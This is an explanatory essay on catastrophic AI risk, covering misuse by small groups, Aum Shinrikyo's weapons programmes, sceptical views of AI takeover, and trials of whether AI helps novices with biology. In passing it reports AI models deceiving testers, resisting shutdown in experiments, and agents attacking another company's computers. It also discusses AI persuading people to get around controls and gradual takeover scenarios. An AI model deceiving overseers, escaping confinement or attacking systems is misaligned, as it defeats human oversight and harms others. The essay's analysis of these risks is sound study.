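Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that alignment could succeed completely and still leave the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in place. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would give people, even if the systems never disobeyed.

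He begins by observing that deep knowledge is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the electronics and the biology without making the weapons possible. Similarly, an AI that understands disease well enough to cure it will also understand how to cause it.

A developer can train its model to withhold dangerous knowledge. Nielsen expects this to be unstable, because other people will set different limits. Armies are unlikely to accept a model that withholds knowledge of weapons, and some open-source developers dislike such limits on principle. Removing the limits can also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open-weight model far more likely to help with pandemic agents, and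 far better at it. So unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence dominates everyone else, other people will have superintelligences that help with whatever the careful developer has forbidden.

They might find a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of people. He says nobody yet knows of one. He accepts that his real worry is scientific ingenuity in general, and that AI matters because it could quickly find things that people would have discovered only after centuries, or never.

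Nielsen even argues that alignment work may increase the danger. One successful alignment method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped set off the race to build stronger AI. He believes that much of the alignment research done at OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the odds of extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he desperately hopes he's wrong.

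The first part of his argument is stronger than the second. Alignment doesn't stop people from using AI to do terrible things, and it's a mistake to treat alignment and misuse as one problem. But a model that refuses to help a terrorist does protect people until the terrorist can get a comparable model that will. An aligned AI might also foresee that a line of research is dangerous and decline to pursue it, as human scientists sometimes have. Researchers who had been working towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, publicly gave up the work after they saw what such organisms might do. Nielsen would reply that someone else will carry on. Much depends on how long the careful developers stay ahead, and theft and falling costs could both shorten that time.

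He takes seriously the objection that people usually deal with the problems of a new technology as they arise. He thinks this will work well for AI in the short term, but doubts it will keep working if changes come too suddenly for institutions to adapt. Shortly before the first atomic bomb exploded, Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that it would never go off, and added that he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

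### How the numbers work

Amodei says in a footnote that he worries about large actors seizing power but small actors causing destruction. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the ones to watch. Where destruction is much easier than defence, even a weak actor can cause it, and there are far more weak actors than strong ones. (He is "likely substantially more" worried about seizures of power overall.)

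A simple formula shows how much difference the number of actors makes. Suppose that *N* actors each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that one particular actor doesn't cause one is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

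| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 2% | about 10% |
| 1,000 small groups | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 1,000 small groups | 0.001% | about 1% |

In the second row, each group is 20 times less likely than a developer to cause a catastrophe, yet the thousand groups together are much more dangerous than the five developers. In the third row, the groups together are much less dangerous. The two sides are equally dangerous when each small group has about a 0.01% chance per year. Nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened that accurately. Two people could therefore agree on how many dangerous groups there are, and that each is very unlikely to succeed, and still disagree completely about which actors to worry about.

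John Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilisations* (2017), uses the same formula to ask how long a civilisation would last once many people could end it. He counted nearly 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used this to estimate how many people might one day be able to use a civilisation-ending genetic technique. With that many people, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting a century only if each person's yearly probability of ending it were about one in 26 million.

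This is alarming only if such a technique exists and all those scientists could use it. Sotos counts only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver enough of it to end civilisation. For nuclear weapons, he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although weapon designs are comparatively well known.

#### What happens when the actors aren't independent

Actors may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology works well enough to give each of the 1,000 groups a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it doesn't work at all. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1%, as in the second row of the table, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that every group fails. Copycat attacks also violate the assumption of independence, since one success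 could make others more likely.

The average chance of success can also be low when one group is very dangerous. If 999 of the groups are harmless and the last one is certain to succeed, the average is again 0.1%, but a catastrophe is certain. Supporters of this view therefore care more about the few most dangerous extremists than about typical ones.

#### Strong actors and weak ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from a few powerful actors or from many weak ones, a question the formula leaves open. They treat an attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete, and assume that powerful actors are better at each step. They find that the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more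 likely source.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five state laboratories each have a 90% chance of completing any given step of an attack, and 1,000 small groups each have a 30% chance. If the attack takes ten steps, a laboratory succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a small group about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If every actor tried once, probably one or two laboratories and no small groups would succeed. If the attack took three steps, about four laboratories and 27 small groups (1,000 × 0.3³) would succeed.

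AI could have the same effect as removing some steps if it made them easy. It would have much less effect if it couldn't help with the hardest step, which might be getting a rare material.

### Why supporters worry most about pandemics

An attacker using bombs needs roughly twice as many to kill twice as many people. A contagious disease keeps spreading after its release without any further action by the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new ones in the twentieth round of infection. The attacker therefore doesn't need a factory or an army.

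The formula for the probability of at least one success therefore fits a pandemic much better than a bomb, because one sufficiently bad pandemic might be enough to destroy civilisation. One city-destroying bomb would be horrific, but civilisation would survive it. In Bostrom's easy-bomb scenario, hundreds of attackers would have to succeed.

AI is also less help with weapons that need scarce materials. Someone with perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb still has to get plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either takes an industrial plant. Expertise is a larger part of the difficulty of making biological weapons, so AI can help more with those. Experiments can measure how much today's models help.

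Criminals and states already use AI for cyberattacks, but Amodei ranks these attacks lower because he thinks that they are much less likely to kill people, certainly in such numbers, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up. In a pandemic, the disease spreads by itself while governments have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He expects much of the damage to happen before governments can respond.

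### Killing millions and ending humanity

Amodei fears millions of deaths, Bostrom's threshold is over a billion deaths, and Nielsen's recipe for ruin would kill nearly everyone. Nielsen often uses "existential risk" for the whole range, reasoning that a smaller catastrophe might lead to a larger one. That is reasonable, but evidence that a small group could kill ten million people is not evidence that it could kill eight billion.

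To end humanity, a disease would have to reach people on remote islands and ships, and keep spreading after everyone who could isolate had done so. It would also have to kill almost everyone it reached, or leave too few survivors to feed themselves and raise children. Even a pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive.

An earlier model, which Sotos describes, suggests that an attack would have to be much worse than one that kills half of everyone to cause extinction. It starts with ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That means a thousand attacks a year at first, yet extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, takes 8,000 years on average. It takes so long because a shrinking population contains fewer attackers, and the survivors have children, so the population can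 recover between attacks. The real world would be less orderly. The model assumes the population grows 2% a year, which people might not manage after a hundred pandemics.

One way a small group's attack could go from mass death to extinction is by setting off further disasters. Nielsen points out that a disease with a very high death rate would leave the survivors exposed to war and the failure of basic infrastructure. This could make a pandemic much worse, but it doesn't explain why none of the scattered groups of survivors would recover.

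The other is a weapon unlike known diseases. Mirror bacteria are the usual example. Immune systems might fail to recognise them and other organisms might be unable to digest them, so they could spread through the environment as well as from person to person. Amodei says that in the worst case they could destroy all life on Earth, but that there is great scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could make them and what they would do. The scientists who raised the alarm in 2024 thought it plausible that someone could create them within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote might find a way much sooner and help someone use it.

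The attacker would also have to want everyone dead, or be careless enough to kill everyone by mistake. Nielsen notes that some apocalyptic groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, expected their members to survive as a chosen few. Such a group has no reason to release something it knows would kill its members, though it could easily misjudge what it had made.

A small group that wanted to kill millions might need only a known kind of disease and expert advice from an AI. Ending humanity would probably require something nobody has invented yet, and an AI able to invent it. A developer would almost certainly have that AI first, and if people are right to fear the developers, humanity might be destroyed before the small group could use it.

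## The view that both dangers are overstated

Nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence or used AI to start a pandemic, so both previous views depend on predictions. Sceptics think these predictions leave out most of the steps between a clever machine and a catastrophe. They can still believe that AI is useful and can do harm. There are two groups of sceptics, whose arguments are largely separate: some study terrorists and remember similar alarm about earlier technologies, while others study AI and how people adopt new inventions.

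### Why terrorists prefer simple weapons

In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed many of its bombs with the Memopark, a cheap Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. This was fairly typical of terrorists, who mostly apply their ingenuity to finding new uses for cheap, reliable things that anyone can buy.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorists have reasons to keep using familiar weapons. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it first gives the police more chances to find the people involved. Guns and a few types of bomb, which were used in over 80% of attacks in the last decade, already produce the fear and publicity that terrorists want. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore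 expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They think it will help most with propaganda, recruitment and fraud, and make the least capable attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics or bungles the logistics, and AI can't eliminate those problems.

Instructions are also only part of what a weapon-maker needs. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State learned by trial and error to build increasingly lethal vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria. Towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs fell, mainly because the group's enemies had killed so many of its skilled engineers. The group had lost tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down.

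Sceptics can also point to earlier false alarms. Tony Blair used the fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 Barack Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. By mid-2026 nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and meanwhile attackers had killed many people with knives and vehicles. These failed predictions don't prove that the next one is wrong, but they do suggest that what terrorists could conceivably do with a technology is a poor guide to what they will do.

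In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. By his count, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed 5. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI can help with all three, and groups such as Boko Haram already use it.

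Brobst accepts that AI could help terrorists, but people who doubt that terrorists could use it to destroy the world can draw on his argument. Killing a million people would take nearly 6,000 bombings as deadly as the one in Oklahoma City, so AI could make bombers much more effective without bringing any of them close to causing a global catastrophe.

#### Whether those habits would last

Terrorism researchers have also underestimated threats. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many others dismissed early warnings about drones. They imagined terrorists flying something like the American Predator, which the US military could easily shoot down. The Islamic State adapted small commercial drones instead.

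Terrorists avoided drones while they were expensive and began using them once they were cheap, as the research on their preference for cheap, easily adapted tools would predict. If AI made a biological weapon cheap and reliable, the same preference would make that weapon more attractive. Terrorists' habits are therefore good evidence about what they will do with present AI, but weak evidence about what they would do with much stronger systems.

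Another part of the argument doesn't depend on how good AI gets. Most terrorist groups have political aims and supporters, and a pandemic would kill those supporters too. CSIS makes this argument even about the Islamic State. It doesn't apply to cults that want the world to end, or to people whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to protect. Bostrom and Amodei worry about these people, and researchers can learn little about them by studying typical terrorists.

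### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group of this kind to have tried is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s. Asahara taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. The cult made money from donations, courses and businesses such as computer shops, and estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion. It recruited scientists and engineers from good universities. Japanese police were slow to investigate a legally recognised religion, so the cult had years to work on weapons with little interference.

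Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. In 1990 members tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed what they had produced from vehicles around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1992 Asahara took a group to Zaire, apparently to bring back the Ebola virus, but there is no sign that they got it. In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists who later examined samples found that the bacteria matched a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is practically harmless to people.

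The chemical programme did better. Its trained organic chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, made the nerve agent sarin. The cult built a factory meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, one of whom died years later.

On 20 March 1995, expecting a police raid within days, five members left leaking bags of impure, hurriedly made sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Most sources count 13 deaths, or 14 including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. More than 5,000 people sought medical treatment. Breaking Defense gives a death toll of 19, perhaps by adding the early counts for Tokyo (12) and Matsumoto (7). The police then arrested the cult's leaders, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and 12 others, including Endo and Tsuchiya.

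#### What its failure shows

Sceptics take Aum as evidence that these weapons are hard to make. The group had money, laboratories, scientists and years of freedom to work, a combination hardly any terrorist group has had, yet its biological weapons apparently hurt nobody. Even the Tokyo attack killed less than a tenth as many people as the truck bomb in Oklahoma City did a month later. Al-Qaeda also spent heavily on chemical and biological research but never demonstrated a serious weapon.

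The opposing interpretation is that Aum failed because it lacked good advice. The cult sprayed a strain over a city without realising it was harmless, a mistake that an experienced microbiologist would probably have caught. It did have a capable chemical specialist, and it carried out two deadly chemical attacks. An AI with expert knowledge could have given Endo the kind of technical support that Amodei fears.

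The second interpretation explains the anthrax failure better, but it doesn't explain the sarin factory, where Aum had a good chemist and still couldn't produce sarin on the scale it wanted. Running a plant that makes tonnes of a chemical takes different skills from making a small amount. An adviser also depends on what its users tell it. Aum's scientists worked for a leader who had ordered the murder of a member who wanted to leave, and people in that position don't always report their failures honestly.

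Two of Aum's difficulties would therefore remain even with excellent AI. Dysfunctional organisations make poor use of advice, and a large weapons project is hard to hide from police who are looking for one. The shortage of expertise, however, protects people only while AI is a worse teacher than a human expert, and laboratory trials with novices can test how close it is to catching up.

### Whether intelligence would give AI unlimited power

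The sceptical case about developers concerns the machines rather than the people who build them. In *The Myth of AGI*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that predictions of an AI takeover make three connected mistakes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Mueller later published the argument in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

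The first mistake, as he sees it, is to think that progress in machine learning leads to an unlimited, all-purpose intelligence. The second is to assume that machines would have humanlike goals and a wish to survive. The third is to assume that an intelligent enough machine would gain unlimited power over physical resources and human institutions.

The second criticism concerns experiments in which models deceive people or resist being switched off. Mueller argues that nobody has established how a model would get from misbehaving in a laboratory to acting as an independent agent with purposes of its own. It's fair to ask for that explanation, because researchers often design these tests to provoke bad behaviour. But the instrumental convergence argument applies to any machine that steers towards some outcome, whether or not it has humanlike desires.

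The distinction between how AI behaves in the laboratory and in the world was also easier to defend before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers during a test. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes how security sceptics see the attack as an ordinary failure of badly confined software with too many privileges. They may be right about how the agents got out, but that wouldn't explain why the agents then attacked anyone.

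#### Physical limits

Mueller's third criticism is the most likely to hold for AI far more capable than today's. However fast an AI is, cells take time to grow, concrete takes time to set, and researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

A standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

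1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half of a ten-year project is thinking, even an AI that thinks infinitely fast would only shorten it to five years. For the project to finish within a year, thinking would have to make up at least 90% of the original work. The same limit applies to a more intelligent AI unless it also reduces the other work.

It might not stay the same, though. A better scientist can choose experiments that settle a question sooner, run many of them at once, or avoid the need for some of them. The limits are real, but nobody knows how close human researchers are to them.

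To take over, an AI would also need only more power than its opponents, which it could get by using people, hacked machines or a contagious disease. In Forethought's scenarios, people build the robots and put AI in charge of them for ordinary commercial or military reasons. Physical limits are a good argument against an AI conquering the world in an afternoon, but a much weaker one against a takeover that lasts several years and has human help. The sceptics' argument still supports expecting a slower takeover, which would give people more chances to notice and respond.

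### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) accepts that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but doubts that greater capability will quickly give AI much power over the world.

They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories had electricity for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because most of the benefit came only after owners redesigned the factories around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. A program for detecting sepsis, sold by the American company Epic, seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like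 this make hospitals cautious about letting software make decisions.

AI companies are less cautious about using their own products. The loss-of-control scenario starts inside a developer, which can use a new system for research the same week it invents it. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code. So the history of electricity is a better guide to when AI will transform hospitals than to when it will transform AI research.

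Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better AI research is dangerous only if somebody gives the resulting system power. This is their main disagreement with people like Yudkowsky, who expect a sufficiently capable AI to acquire power whatever anyone does and therefore think the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power from the AI. They suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

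Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to give AI responsibility gradually, as it proves reliable. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that is told to make paperclips takes over the world to get more metal. They instead imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if the robot steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

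This is persuasive about a system that makes its mistakes openly, but less so about one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of deception. That may be enough for present models. For it to work on much stronger ones, detection would have to improve faster than deception, and Amodei's report that a model could sometimes tell when it was being tested is discouraging.

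#### Two predictions that could prove them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to compare AI with an unaided human, since people can use AI too. At chess, machines easily beat unaided people, and a person with a chess program can hardly do better than play its suggested moves. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

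Good evidence against either prediction would undermine one of their reasons for thinking that people will stay in charge. The second prediction, about persuasion, leaves some room for argument over what counts as a test. They don't think persuading people to give a small sum to charity tests it much, because people often do that willingly. Persuading an engineer to break the rules and unlock a data centre would be much closer to what they mean. Such persuasion would also help an AI get around controls that depend on people.

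#### What they mean by a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the asteroid was going to either hit or miss, and more measurements showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment might likewise be zero, and that research could help show whether it is.

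But a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid because they didn't know whether it would hit Earth. The comparison is also imperfect, because an asteroid's path stays the same while people study it. AI companies keep changing their systems, so a reassuring finding about one model may not apply to the next.

The two men are less reassuring about deliberate misuse than the word "normal" suggests. They think training models to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. An email written for a fraudster can look just like one written for a salesman. They would rather rely on defences at later stages of an attack, such as email filters and checks on people who buy biological materials. This assumes that an attack has to pass through a stage where someone can stop it.

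Their essay leaves out military AI because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but their argument therefore doesn't address the fear that an army will hand its weapons to AI that secretly obeys one man. They also accept that a sufficiently powerful company could destroy itself and civilisation before the market punished its carelessness, but they see such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

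#### How far ahead the argument reaches

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong about a year later, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The critic admits to wanting this too. That wish may well explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show where the argument is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their main claim, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they extend it to AI that improves itself. They argue that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising, but they think that is too far off for anyone to plan for usefully.

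Yudkowsky worries about systems that might arrive after that point, so the two sides are partly describing different periods. They disagree directly about how long the first period will last and whether the outside limits will still be in place when it ends. Some of those limits are physical and would constrain any machine, but others, such as a manager's approval or restricted access to a laboratory, exist only because people choose to keep them. In Stix and colleagues' example, the company gives its AI more computing power and less supervision because the research is going well, which removes the kind of limit that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

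## Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons may have failed because the group lacked good advice, so it matters whether a chatbot can now supply it. When researchers gave AI models written questions about laboratory work, the models beat experts. But when researchers had beginners do laboratory work, those with AI were no more likely to finish it than those without.

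### The written tests

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the widely used Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

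The scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the candidate gets the mark only by selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. On a question with five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would score about 22% (0.74⁵), and at 90% they would score 59% (0.9⁵).

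*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning in different sciences, gives the results for experts and for o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study led by the data and testing company Scale AI, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners questions from the test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores of more recent models.

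| Who answered | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners with internet search | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22% | *Reasoning4Sciences* |
| Beginners with AI and internet search | 28% | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3 alone | 44% | *Reasoning4Sciences* |
| More recent models alone | 55–61% | Hindustan Times |

Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The gap between 5% and 28% supports his view over the argument skeptics used to make, that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find.

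The claim that beginners with AI beat experts is weaker. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, and they alternated between working with and without AI. They had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The beginners did worse with AI than the best models did alone, so the beginners apparently lowered the models' performance. AI didn't help on one long virology task, where the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it scored 58%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which AI would have helped with most. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

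Other researchers have examined the advice that models give. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The same month, according to Hindustan Times, two scientists at the American think tank RAND showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling one virus's genetic material. Neither finding shows how far a beginner would get with this help.

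### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

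An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76, the control group, had the internet but no AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured how much unfiltered models could help a beginner.

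The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no method, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main measure: how many people would complete all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

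Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could have changed the result substantially. The result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. But 73 of the 77 people who had AI failed, which is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 AI could turn most beginners into competent virologists.

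AI looked more useful on narrower measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

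Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely, though the model gave an 86% chance that it helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a measure chosen beforehand.

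Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but both groups did worse. The result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to a researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. But with so few participants succeeding, the trial was too small to detect an effect reliably. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

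The trial used models that are now old. Participants started with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. As of November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

### Why the written tests and the trial disagree

An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner with a dish of dying cells has to do all of that before asking for help, then judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the gap. Their participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, and people who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that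 it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Many of the failures happened because the AI gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sceptics instead attribute the failures to laboratory work's dependence on tacit knowledge that text can't convey. That explanation would be reassuring, because a better chatbot would run into the same barrier.

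In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at a step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials as having chosen correctly, but many of those 56 had also asked for extra pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four others used an unsuitable method.

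That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them did. Their success rate was about 41%, rather than the 21% (12 out of 56) from the original count, so the hands-on barrier was lower than it first appeared. If all 60 had started correctly and done equally well in the laboratory, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

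Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect, but forecasters have overestimated how much better advice would help before.

How much protection the remaining barrier gives depends on which skills an attacker needs. In the SecureBio article *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic technique, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to solve a new problem, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic technique. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task its designers had expected to be hard. But most people in both groups still failed to produce the virus.

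Newer models have not mastered that kind of judgement either. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. However, the criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, and another choice might sometimes have been just as sensible. The study is also small, and the company that ran it, Gamow Labs, was reporting on its own test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests another reason to distrust tidy tests. Many of them use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous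 images.

#### How small gains add up

An attacker has to complete every step, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI can therefore help with some steps and still leave the overall odds of success extremely low. In her example, an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all.

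Her conclusion depends on how many steps AI improves, because a modest gain per step could produce a large gain overall if it applied to nearly all of them. If AI made each of the seven steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of success at each would rise from 50% to 70%, and the chance of completing all seven would rise tenfold, from 0.8% to about 8% (0.7⁷). If it improved only two steps by the same amount, the overall chance would rise to just 1.5%.

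The trial doesn't show gains multiplying like this. If AI had made people 1.4 times as likely to complete each of three core tasks, the AI group would have been about 2.7 times as likely to complete them all, which is slightly above the statistical range for the main result. The gain per task may have been smaller than 1.4-fold, or AI may have helped people with tasks they would have managed anyway.

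### How developers classify their models

Developers can't wait for a trial each time they release a model, so they set thresholds in advance and decide whether each model has reached them. OpenAI has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In 2025, as a precaution, it began treating some models as High without firm evidence that they met that description. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year, because all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons.

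Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns well-resourced teams that lack the rare expertise to design a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the first threshold but not the second.

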